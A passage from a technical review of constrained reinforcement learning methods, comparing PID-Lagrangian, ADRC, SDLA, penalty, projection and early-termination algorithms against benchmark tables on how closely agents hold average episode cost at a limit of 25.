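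Stooke and colleagues built this rule into PPO, with a few changes to handle a fast-changing λ. They divided the training objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier would shift the balance between reward and cost without making the whole update larger. At λ = 9, cost has a weight of 0.9 and reward 0.1. They also divided the traditional baseline's objective by 1 + λ. They used separate networks to predict reward and cost, and they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because the cost estimates were noisy. The controller took the undiscounted episode cost as input, so it targeted the same quantity that the benchmark reports.

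### What the 2020 experiments found

Stooke and colleagues trained agents with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on DoggoButton1, one of the hardest tests, in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting K_P to 1 eliminated the oscillation and kept the return good.

They then varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. Under integral control alone, a larger K_I made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The invented example behaves the same way, because a faster multiplier reduces the excess before it has grown much. When the example starts with a cost of 25 and λ = 0, raising the gain from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the peak cost from 34.0 to 29.8 and roughly halves the length of the cycle.

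However, high gain also lowered returns. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared three controllers on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200. Integral control with K_I = 0.1 controlled cost well but earned a lower return than a combined proportional and integral controller (PI) with K_I = 0.001. Over the first 500 updates, the high-gain multiplier repeatedly swung between its extremes, so some updates optimized almost entirely for reward and others almost entirely for cost. The PI controller's multiplier was fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning to earn reward at every update.

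Noise probably explains much of this. The first 500 updates covered 7 million steps, or about 14 episodes per update, and the average cost over so few episodes can easily be off by several units. In the invented example, an error of 5 moves λ by 0.25 at a gain of 0.05, but at a gain of 0.2 it moves λ by 1, which is as large as the balancing value.

On DoggoGoal2 with a proportional term of 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation fell to the noise level once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high until K_I approached 0.1. The usable range of K_I therefore spanned about three orders of magnitude.

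To compare runs by their whole history, the study summed the violations over all training rounds:

summed violation = Σ max(0, C_k − d)

where C_k is the average episode cost in round k. This corrects a weakness of the 2019 violation score, which depended on where cost happened to be when training ended. In the invented example, both versions average 25.0 over rounds 0 to 13, but the summed violation is 22.8 for the undamped version and 8.1 for the damped one. Like the 2019 score, the sum gives no credit for cost below the limit.

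On this measure, PI control did better than integral control alone in all four environments that Stooke and colleagues tested (PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2), provided K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. The result for each setting was an average of four runs. On DoggoGoal2, PI control also reached combinations of high return and low summed violation that integral control alone did not reach at any setting.

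Unlike the other two terms, the derivative term could act before any violation. On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, it removed the overshoot from both the integral and the PI controller, and it could slow the rise of cost towards the limit. Suppose cost goes from 10 to 16 when the limit is 25 and the integral I is 0. Integral control leaves λ at 0, but a derivative gain of 0.1 raises it to 0.6, so the agent is penalized for cost while it is still well within the limit.

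This early penalty slows the approach to the limit but doesn't change the level where cost settles. When cost levels off, ∂ goes to zero, and so does the penalty it produced. In practice, measured cost always fluctuates, which keeps the average of ∂ slightly above zero, but the integral term falls to compensate. Stooke and colleagues thought a slower approach would help people monitoring a system during training by giving them more time to step in.

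The right gains also depend on the reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the λ needed to balance reward against cost is also ten times as large, so the old gains are ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost part of the policy update to the same size as the reward part. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, this made training almost identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

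### Later results and the problem of tuning

*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its version of the Car Goal task, both had a mean return of 2.91, and their mean costs during training were 13.72 and 16.65. But the unconstrained agent's mean cost was only 19.88, so this task left less room for a better controller to show an advantage than the Doggo tasks did.

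PID looks stronger on HASARD, a newer benchmark in which agents act on first-person camera images. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists archived HASARD results for PPO with a PID multiplier and for PPO-Lagrangian, on six tasks at three difficulty levels. The limit is 50 on three tasks and 5 on the others. By a count of the published averages, the PID agents finished within 5% of the limit in 16 of the 18 settings. Across all 18, they were above the limit in nine and below it in nine. The PPO-Lagrangian agents finished above the limit in 15 settings, usually by 4% to 15%. The PID agents also earned more reward in all 18 settings.

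A controller aiming at a setpoint should produce an even split above and below the limit. This split also means that half of these agents failed the constraint, mostly by a percent or two, and that a ranking rule with a strict pass mark would separate them largely by luck.

The main complaint about PID is that its gains must be tuned. *CSPO* (2026) describes the method as reducing oscillation and overshoot but adding more settings to tune. Yu and colleagues also describe it as depending on tuned gains, citing the 2020 paper and *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). The theory is also unfinished. *SPPID* (2026) calls the 2020 rule heuristic. It cites recent work showing that PI control is equivalent to a well-studied form of constrained optimization, but says it remains unclear how to add a derivative term and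 still guarantee convergence.

PID gains are harder to tune when there are several constraints. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested PID on a task in which a ball-shaped robot has to follow a circle. The robot incurs separate costs for leaving a boundary, going too fast and going too slowly, and each cost has its own limit and multiplier. They tested every combination of two K_P values, five K_I values and three K_D values with five random seeds, for 150 runs in total. The costs tracked their limits fairly stably only within a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001.

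One reason is that a penalty for moving too fast pushes the robot towards the minimum speed, and a penalty for moving too slowly pushes it towards the maximum, so each multiplier disturbs the quantity that another controls. Lim and Yoo suggest that the robustness reported in 2020 for single constraints can weaken when a shared policy couples several constraints.

Two details of the experiment make the narrow range less certain. Each published curve pools every run with the same value of one gain, so the curve for K_I = 0.01 would hide a combination that worked well if the other combinations with that value did badly. Lim and Yoo also write the PID rule so that it adds to the previous λ, whereas the 2020 algorithm computes λ afresh in each round. As written, their rule would accumulate the proportional term and accumulate the integral term twice, which would tend to cause swings. But they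 used other researchers' code for this baseline, so the formula may not match what they ran.

### A moving target on the way to the limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree that PID reduces oscillation, but argue that its performance is highly sensitive to the gains and that good gains rarely carry over from one task to another. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, they try to remove much of this tuning by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering.

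Zhang and colleagues add an observer to the PID controller. The observer is a small running calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from disturbances, meaning everything other than the multiplier, such as noise or the agent's own learning. The controller then compensates for that estimate. They also derive a lower bound on the observer's gain above which the system should be stable, so a user can choose a gain above the bound instead of searching over a set of gains. The bound still depends on constants that describe how strongly and how quickly the disturbances vary.

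The other change is to the target. At the start of training, an agent's cost may be far above the limit, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once will overshoot. ADRC-Lagrangian therefore compares cost with a reference path r(t), which starts at the agent's initial cost and moves smoothly to d. If cost is initially steady at C₀, the path is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With an initial cost of 65, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1 per round, the target is 54.4 after 10 rounds, 41.2 after 20 and 26.6 after 50. The path deliberately allows some violation early on. By the same formula, an agent that starts below the limit gets a target that climbs to it.

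Zhang and colleagues prove that PID is a special case of their rule, and report that on OmniSafe benchmarks the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%, with competitive reward. The formula still accumulates the difference between cost and a reference path that ends at the limit d, so cost should still settle at d, although ADRC changes how it gets there. If the 67% reduction was measured over all of training, much of it could come from a smaller overshoot early on.

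### The cost that the controller measures

A controller can only hold the measured cost at the limit. If the measurement is off by a fixed amount, the true cost settles away from the limit by the same amount, however well the gains are tuned.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the PID rule but feeds it the measured cost plus a correction that includes an additional, intrinsic cost. If the correction averaged 3, the controller would hold the sum at the limit of 25 and the measured cost at about 22. The margin comes entirely from the change to the controller's input.

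*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) examines a mismatch that common implementations have by default. The policy update uses a neural network's estimate of cost because it needs a differentiable quantity, while the multiplier update uses the raw cost of recent episodes. In an environment that keeps changing, the estimate lags behind the raw cost.

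Baelde also compared the default step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. The multiplier's step size is 167 times the policy's in OpenAI's 2019 code and 117 times in OmniSafe. These ratios are upper bounds on the difference in speed, but they suggest that the multiplier changes faster than the policy, while the convergence proofs researchers usually cite assume it changes more slowly. A slow enough multiplier cannot oscillate, because the policy has time to adjust to each new penalty. But it leaves the agent above the limit for longer, which is a practical reason for the large defaults.

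Baelde's analysis concerns environments that vary in a regular cycle, such as online advertising markets with daily peaks. In these environments, a mismatch between the two cost signals can make the multiplier lock to the cycle and swing at half its frequency. In tests with a Lagrangian agent, a proportional term suppressed most of this locking, but most of the loss in return remained. Using one estimate for both updates removes the cause but shifts the cost at which the agent settles by the estimate's bias. If a network's estimate were 3 units too low, the true cost would settle at 28 rather than at the limit of 25. The Safety Gym tasks don't vary in this way, so the resonance doesn't explain the swings of 2020, though the default step sizes apply to both settings.

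### Replacing an all-or-nothing response

Yu and colleagues trace the instability to the minimization problem that determines the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the problem is to find the λ between 0 and some maximum that minimizes λ(d − c). The solution is 0 if c is below d and the maximum if c is above it. With a limit of 25 and a maximum of 10, λ is 0 at a cost of 24.9 and 10 at a cost of 25.1. Similarly, the two-route robot's best route flipped when λ passed 0.2.

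The standard update avoids the jump by taking small steps towards whichever extreme is currently the answer, which causes the lag. Yu and colleagues' Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) changes the problem so that its exact answer varies smoothly with cost. It adds a term, λ²/(2β), that penalizes large multipliers, and replaces the average cost c with c + m, where m is a weighted average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. The algorithm then solves for λ in every round, so the multiplier needs no step size.

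The penalty starts when c + m exceeds d, where m is calculated at λ = 0. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, so the penalty starts at half the limit. Between zero and the maximum, the response is then

λ = β(2c − d)

With the default β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, and ignoring discounting, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1 at 17.5 and 2.5 at 25.

Unlike PID and ADRC, this rule changes where cost settles, because it has no accumulated error that keeps growing until cost reaches the limit. Cost settles at 17.5 if a penalty of 1 is enough to balance the agent's pursuit of reward, and at 32.5, above the limit, if it takes a penalty of 4. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on such violations and show that cost settles exactly at the limit only if β matches the task's balancing multiplier, which nobody knows in advance.

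They tested SDLA within PPO on five of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The clearest differences from PPO-Lagrangian appeared during training:

| Task and method | Updates with cost above 25 | Average overshoot | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
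| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

SDLA's multiplier moved at least ten times as much per update, yet cost was steadier. A smooth multiplier is therefore poor evidence that cost is well controlled, and may mean that the penalty is responding too slowly. The velocity tests had no PID baseline, so they don't show whether SDLA controls cost better than a damped multiplier would.

The scores at the end of training are less clear. SDLA's average costs ranged from 14.2 to 20.4 across the five tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian was also below 25 on four of them and slightly lower than SDLA on three. On Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost averaged 13.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6 between seeds, so it did not reliably finish that far below the limit. In a rerun that logged all of training on that task, more than 40% of its updates were over the limit.

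Yu and colleagues' ablation, which removed or replaced parts of SDLA, suggests that starting the penalty early is not enough to produce a margin. In one variant, the penalty always started at half the limit, and the response matched SDLA's when all episodes had the same cost. On Ant, this variant's final cost was 25.5, compared with 19.7 for SDLA, and it exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

The shift in where average cost settles is much clearer on HASARD. SDLA's average cost was between 6% and 93% of the limit across the 18 settings, and always lower than the PID agent's. SDLA also earned more reward than the PID agent in 17 of the 18. If both agents had found the best policy for their level of cost, the one with the lower cost could not have earned more reward. The PID agents had therefore reached the limit without getting as much reward as was possible at that cost, so an average cost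 at the limit is not evidence that an agent has reached the constrained optimum. The comparison uses new SDLA runs and archived runs of the older methods, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

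## The OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium navigation tables: which algorithms settle near 25

OmniSafe's on-policy benchmark compares the Lagrangian methods and CPO with later algorithms that use penalties or projections. In theory, nearly all of them should finish at the cost limit of 25. On the eight navigation tasks, only the methods that combine TRPO with an adjustable multiplier came close to the limit with any regularity, and some of their scores near 25 came from robots that had hardly learned the task.

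The eight tasks are Goal and Button at levels 1 and 2, each with the Point and Car robots. Every agent trained for 10 million steps. The table below gives OmniSafe's scores on five of the tasks, with the average return first and the average episode cost second:

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointGoal2 | PointButton1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 27.2, 45.9 | 36.6, 55.6 | 25.6, 202.3 | 30.6, 134.4 | 22.0, 343.2 |
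| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5, 23.0 | 27.0, 26.8 | 4.6, 26.0 | 6.9, 31.2 | −0.4, 37.5 |
| TRPO-PID | 19.2, 21.4 | 25.5, 28.9 | 1.7, 23.5 | 6.4, 27.9 | −0.3, 15.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0, 25.8 | 13.3, 21.7 | 2.0, 41.2 | 4.6, 20.8 | 0.3, 55.5 |
| CPO | 20.5, 28.8 | 25.5, 43.3 | 2.5, 40.8 | 4.0, 40.0 | 0.8, 37.9 |
| PCPO | 18.6, 23.0 | 21.6, 38.4 | 1.1, 51.9 | 2.7, 49.4 | 0.4, 40.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0, 33.7 | 15.2, 31.7 | 2.2, 37.9 | 5.9, 38.2 | 0.2, 31.8 |
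| CUP | 14.4, 19.0 | 6.1, 36.1 | 1.1, 107.3 | 3.5, 39.6 | 1.5, 103.2 |
| P3O | 1.6, 31.1 | −1.1, 50.6 | 0.3, 65.8 | −0.3, 52.9 | −2.1, 43.8 |

TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 22.98 on PointGoal1, 25.10 on PointButton2, 26.00 on PointGoal2 and 26.80 on CarGoal1. Plain TRPO's costs on those four tasks ranged from 46 to 202. TRPO-Lagrangian brought them all close to 25, as expected of a method that keeps adjusting the penalty until cost equals 25. But its cost was well above 25 on CarButton1 (37.54) and CarGoal2 (39.98).

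The next table covers all eight tasks. The means and counts are calculated from OmniSafe's averages.

| Algorithm | Range of average costs | Mean | Tasks above 25 | Tasks from 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-PID | 15.2 to 30.0 | 24.0 | 4 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20.4 to 40.0 | 28.7 | 6 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.8 to 55.5 | 32.6 | 5 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 17.9 to 46.8 | 33.7 | 7 | 0 |
| CPO | 28.8 to 48.9 | 40.1 | 8 | 1 |
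| PCPO | 23.0 to 51.9 | 42.8 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O | 28.5 to 85.9 | 50.3 | 8 | 1 |
| CUP | 19.0 to 173.7 | 78.6 | 7 | 0 |

TRPO-PID, which uses a PID controller to set the Lagrange multiplier, never exceeded 30.00. It finished above the limit of 25 on four tasks and below it on four, the same even split as the PID agents on HASARD. CPO and P3O finished above the limit on all eight.

### Penalties that start at the limit

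P3O is short for penalized PPO. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constraint with a charge on any cost above the limit. Leaving out the details of how PPO estimates return and cost, each update tries to maximize

R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)

where κ is the penalty factor. While cost is below d, the second term is zero and the agent simply pursues reward. Above d, each extra unit of cost loses κ.

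The two-route robot from earlier shows why this can work with a fixed κ. The robot gains 0.2 of return for each unit of cost. If κ is 0.3, each unit of cost above 25 adds 0.2 of return but incurs a penalty of 0.3, so the best average cost is exactly 25, and it is still 25 if κ is 3. If κ is only 0.1, the added return always exceeds the penalty, and the robot takes the straight route every time at a cost of 60. A Lagrange multiplier fixed at 0.3 would instead make the robot take the detour every time, because the Lagrangian penalizes cost below the limit too.

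Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that the penalized update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the constrained problem's largest multiplier. Optimization theorists call such a penalty exact.

Smoother penalties don't have this property. Suppose the penalty is (κ/2)(C − d)² when the cost C is above the limit d. A very small excess then adds almost no penalty, so the agent always goes a little over. The two-route robot would exceed the limit by 0.2/κ, which is 2 units when κ is 0.1.

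A logarithmic barrier has the opposite effect. *IPO* (2019), which introduced interior-point policy optimization, adds this term to PPO's objective:

log(d − C) / t

The term falls towards minus infinity as cost approaches d from below, and a larger t makes the fall more abrupt. The agent settles where one more unit of cost would add as much return as the barrier term would take away. For a task with multiplier λ*, that leaves a gap of about 1/(λ*t) below the limit. The two-route robot's gap would be 5/t, or 0.25 with t = 20, one of the values that *IPO* uses to illustrate the barrier. The gap shrinks as t grows and the barrier gets closer to a true constraint.

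Zhang and colleagues object that the barrier needs a starting policy that already meets the limit and can cause numerical problems when the barrier term becomes very large. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues list IPO among the library's algorithms but leave it out of the score table, so the table can't show whether a barrier keeps agents inside the limit on these tasks.

κ is hard to choose in P3O because it has to exceed a multiplier that nobody knows in advance. A very large κ is also risky, because P3O predicts a new policy's results from states that the old policy visited, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to κ. They suggest raising κ gradually up to a maximum, or rescaling the reward and cost estimates so that one fixed κ suits many tasks.

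### Steps followed by a projection

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, which splits CPO's update into two parts. PCPO takes a full TRPO step towards more reward, ignoring cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the notation used earlier for CPO, where g and b are the gradients of return and cost and c is the current excess, the two parts are

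x₁ = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) H⁻¹g

x = x₁ − max(0, (bᵀx₁ + c) / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

If the reward step would break the limit, multiplying the second line by bᵀ gives bᵀx + c = 0, so the predicted cost equals the limit exactly. In this version, "nearest" refers to the change in action probabilities. Another version uses ordinary distance between parameters. In the 2020 experiments, the better choice depended on the task.

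FOCOPS and CUP avoid the matrix H. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the paper that introduced CUP, describes FOCOPS as a two-step method. FOCOPS starts by asking what the best update would be if it could set the probability of every action in every state directly. The answer has the form

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp((A(s,a) − νA_c(s,a)) / τ)

where π_k is the current policy, A and A_c are the reward and cost advantages of an action, ν is a weight on cost, and τ controls how far the policy can move. Take an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and let τ be 1.5. With ν at 0.2, the formula multiplies the action's probability by 1.49, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. With ν at 1, it multiplies it by 0.51. FOCOPS then trains the neural network to match these target probabilities as closely as it can.

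CUP first improves the policy for reward, then looks for a policy close to the improved one with lower predicted cost, again with a weight ν on cost. Both algorithms adjust ν much as a Lagrangian method adjusts λ, so they should settle at the limit if the network can follow the adjustments. A cap on ν that is too low for the task can let cost settle above the limit.

### Theory against the scores

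In theory, then, CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, the Lagrangian methods, and P3O with a large enough κ all stop at the limit, and none is designed to leave a margin. But in OmniSafe's table, the penalty and projection methods mostly finished well above 25.

PCPO and CPO had similar mean costs, 42.8 and 40.1. This makes sense because both rely on the same kind of prediction, so if CPO's steps tend to have more cost than predicted, PCPO's probably do too. PCPO earned less return than CPO on seven of the eight tasks. FOCOPS, which keeps adjusting a weight on cost, did better on cost than either. But CUP adjusts a weight in the same way and had the highest mean cost of all, so an adjustable weight is not enough by itself to control cost.

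P3O's returns ranged from −2.1 to 1.6, which doesn't fit the idea that its costs came from too small a κ. If κ had been too small, its agents would have gone over the limit because the extra reward was worth the penalty, and they would have earned high returns.

A κ that was too large would explain the results somewhat better. OmniSafe's suggested settings collect only 20 full episodes per update, so the cost estimates are noisy. Near the limit, P3O's penalty would switch on after some batches and off after others. With a large κ, the updates with the penalty on would focus almost entirely on reducing cost, which could stop the agent from learning to reach its goals. However, such an agent should at least have learned to avoid hazards, and these agents had not.

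Zhang and colleagues reported that P3O did much better on two simpler tasks, Circle and Gather, where it beat CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on both return and constraint satisfaction. They also reported stable learning for a wide range of κ. The poor navigation scores come from one later implementation, so they may reflect its settings as much as the method.

### Cost that earns nothing

The case for boundary-hugging depends on agents earning more return when they incur more cost, so a cost near 25 supports it only if the agent gained return by incurring that cost.

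TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID failed to learn the task in CarButton2, and it is mostly an accident that their average costs, 20.36 and 27.90, were close to the limit of 25. Their returns were −1.68 and −2.95, while plain TRPO's was 20.51. A robot that stood still would have done better than both, with a return of about 0 and probably a lower cost.

P3O on CarGoal1 is another clear case, with a return of −1.10 and a cost of 50.58. The Goal task rewards robots for moving closer to the goal, so a negative average return means that, on average, they ended up farther from it than they started and reached few goals or none.

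The table has 64 scores for the constrained algorithms listed above on the eight tasks. In 17 of them, the average cost is between 20 and 30. Only six of those 17 also have at least half of plain TRPO's return, all on PointGoal1 or CarGoal1. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and the best policy that respects a tight limit may well earn less than that. But on PointGoal2, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 4.64 at a cost of 26.00, while a version of TRPO that ends each episode once the cost reaches the limit earned 8.62 at a cost of 25.00. As with the PID agents on HASARD, a cost near the limit did not mean that an agent had found the best policy.

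The theory fits PointGoal1 best. TRPO-PID earned a return of 19.2 at a cost of 21.4, CPO earned 20.5 at 28.8, and plain TRPO earned 27.2 at 45.9. Each extra unit of cost went with very roughly 0.3 units of extra return. CPO exceeded the limit, but it gained some return by doing so.

On CarGoal1, CPO gained nothing by exceeding the cost limit. Its agents had a return of 25.5 at a cost of 43.3, while TRPO-Lagrangian's had a return of 27.0 at a cost of 26.8. Exceeding the limit can therefore benefit an algorithm on one task but not on another.

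### What the ± covers

OmniSafe gives PPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 as 25.80 ± 34.99. Cost can't be negative, so the episodes can't be spread evenly around the average. Many must have had costs much lower than 25, and some far higher. For example, 65% of episodes with a cost of 0 and 35% with a cost of 73 would give about the same figures.

The caption of this table doesn't define the ±. On the same page, the caption of a table of unconstrained algorithms describes its figures as means and standard deviations from 10 evaluation runs covering several seeds. OmniSafe's benchmark script lists five seeds. The averages are consistent with 10 episodes per seed, or 50 in total, because an average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, and so is every navigation cost in the tables above except TRPO-PID's.

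The standard deviations, however, seem to measure different things for different algorithms. P3O's cost on PointGoal2 is 65.84 ± 195.76, a standard deviation nearly three times the mean. For five non-negative seed averages, it could be at most about 2.2 times the mean, so P3O's figure must reflect differences between single episodes. CPO's and PCPO's costs on the humanoid velocity task are 0.18 ± 0.36 and 0.24 ± 0.48. Both standard deviations are exactly twice the mean, as they would be if four of five seed averages were zero, so they seem to reflect differences between seeds.

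If this inference is right, the ± of 34.99 for PPO-Lagrangian probably measures variation between episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian's ± of 8.45 on the same task would measure variation between seeds, after averaging over episodes. The table therefore doesn't show that TRPO-Lagrangian behaves more steadily from one episode to the next, even though its ± is smaller.

On either reading, the averages are uncertain by about 4 or 5 units. PPO-Lagrangian's 25.80 and TRPO-Lagrangian's 22.98 could both come from agents with a true average of 25, so one being above the limit and the other below means little.

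CPO's excess is harder to explain by chance. If its true average cost were 25 on every task, all eight measured averages would exceed the limit only about once in 256 tries. On PointButton1, its cost was 40.00 with a standard deviation of just 4.52.

### The same algorithms in other code

The OmniSafe paper's appendix reports the same numbers for the algorithms discussed here, so it is not an independent check on these scores. The Safety-Gymnasium paper reports its own results, from a separate library called SafePO.

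For TRPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues report costs of 22.87 on PointGoal1, 24.94 on PointButton2 and 27.28 on CarGoal1. Each is within half a unit of OmniSafe's figure, although OmniSafe's standard deviations on those tasks range from 5.6 to 9.0. Separate runs would rarely agree so closely, so the two tables may share some training runs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were known to be separate.

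PPO-Lagrangian's results agree much less well between the two libraries. Its cost was 37.62 on PointGoal1 and 9.84 on CarGoal1 in SafePO, compared with 25.80 and 21.72 in OmniSafe. On CarGoal1, PPO with a PID controller had a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 61.71 in SafePO, compared with 10.60 and 30.66 in OmniSafe. For these PPO-based methods, a single average cost near 25 is not evidence that the algorithm reliably settles there.

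Ji and colleagues provide a better check by comparing SafePO with other people's code, including OpenAI's from 2019 and the independent library RL-Safety-Algorithms. The figures below are average costs divided by the limit of 25, so 1 means exactly at the limit.

| Algorithm | Code | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.75 |
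| CPO | OpenAI | 1.99 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 2.05 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| FOCOPS | Original code | 1.53 | 2.45 | 3.74 | 6.02 |

CPO finished above the limit in all 12 cases, and TRPO-Lagrangian never exceeded it by more than 29%. The difference between the two methods therefore doesn't depend on one team's code, although one team ran the comparison. The size of CPO's excess varied between libraries. On PointGoal1, its cost was 10% over the limit in SafePO and about double the limit in the other two. Some of the overshoot in 2019 probably came from OpenAI's implementation, but SafePO's version still exceeded the limit on every task.

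FOCOPS varied even more between implementations. With the original code, it earned between 53% and 81% of unconstrained PPO's return on these tasks and reached up to six times the limit. SafePO's version came much closer to the limit but earned only between 4% and 56% of PPO's return. The original agents learned the tasks without respecting the constraint, whereas SafePO's agents learned little on the Button tasks.

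### More robots and tasks

The Safety-Gymnasium paper also covers the Ant, Racecar and Doggo robots and the Push and Circle tasks. Over its 20 navigation tasks at level 1, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 12 and came within 20% of it on only five, so the eight tasks in OmniSafe's table make the algorithm look more reliable than it is. CPO also exceeded the limit on 12 tasks, but its excess averaged about 14 units of cost over all 20, compared with about 9 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

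In the Circle task, which rewards a robot for driving round a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area, agents can learn well and still exceed the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 37.4 on CarCircle1, compared with 21.9 for unconstrained PPO, but its cost was 69.3. PPO's cost was 209.

On DoggoGoal2, all eight constrained algorithms stayed within the cost limit, seven of them with a cost of exactly 0, but none learned the task. Their returns were at most 0.28, compared with 42.0 for unconstrained PPO. The 2019 Doggo results showed the same pattern.

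Ji and colleagues sorted agents' costs during training into bands, from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in the two extreme bands than CPO, which was steadier but usually settled too high. Adding a PID controller to PPO reduced the time in the strongly unsafe band. They also found larger swings on navigation tasks than on velocity tasks, which they link to the random layouts.

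### Penalty methods since 2025

Newer work has tried to fix the weaknesses of penalty methods without changing where they aim. *CSPO* makes the general complaint that such methods need careful tuning, and otherwise produce either overcautious agents or lasting violations. Its own algorithm keeps a Lagrange multiplier and adds a squared penalty above the limit. The total weight on cost becomes

λ + αw max(0, C − d)

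where α sets the strength of the correction. The factor w is larger when changes to the policy's parameters have little effect on cost, so that a policy in a flat region gets a stronger push. A squared penalty alone would leave the agent slightly over the limit, but here λ keeps rising until the excess is gone. The added term then vanishes. It works rather like the proportional term in a PID controller, except that it acts only above the limit. *CSPO* proves that its solutions are those of the original constrained problem, so cost should still settle at the limit. It reports faster recovery from violations and higher returns within the constraint than earlier primal-dual and penalty-based methods, on both navigation and locomotion tasks.

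*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an exact penalty, like P3O, but limits how quickly an agent can use up its budget. If cost is currently C, the remaining budget is d − C. Write u for the share of it that an update is predicted to use. The method limits the quantity

−u − log(1 − u)

which grows as u grows, and so the rule amounts to a cap on u. With a cap of 10%, an agent that starts at a cost of 0 can reach 2.5 after one update, 16.3 after 10 and 24.9 after 50. If the predictions are accurate, it approaches the limit from below and never crosses it. The margin shrinks with every update, though, so an agent that can still gain reward from cost will end up almost exactly at 25.

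## Algorithms that enforce a budget in every episode: early termination, Sauté and Simmer

The algorithms discussed so far limit average cost, so an agent can offset one very high-cost episode with several low-cost ones. Three other algorithms in OmniSafe give the agent a budget for each episode. Early termination ends the episode when the budget runs out. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has spent it. Simmer does the same but changes the size of the budget during training.

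### Ending the episode

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that people usually stop when they meet danger, and seldom practise behaving well in the middle of it. An agent that should never exceed its limit doesn't need to learn what to do after exceeding it, so training can skip that part.

The agent earns its normal reward while b, its cost so far in the episode, is at most the budget C. Once b > C, the environment moves to a state the agent cannot leave, and the agent receives a termination reward r_e. Sun and colleagues prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy under this scheme is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. Their proof concerns deterministic environments, which have no randomness to average over. In Safety-Gymnasium, layouts change between episodes, so a budget for each episode is stricter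 than a limit on the average.

Suppose the robot in the two-route example can change routes partway, and that reward and cost build up evenly along each route. If the episode ends when cost reaches 25, a robot that goes straight covers 41.7% of the route and earns only 11.25, while the detour earns 15. A better plan is to go straight for 40% of the episode, at a cost of 24, and take the detour for the rest, which earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 15 = 19.8. The best policy under the average limit earned 20, so the stricter limit hardly reduces return here. The robot's cost still ends up next to the limit, but in every episode rather than just on average.

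To follow this plan reliably, the robot needs to track how much of its budget it has used. Sun and colleagues therefore note that in tasks with a budget, the policy should observe both the remaining budget and the remaining time. They avoid the need for this in their own experiments by allowing no cost at all, so the first unsafe step ends the episode.

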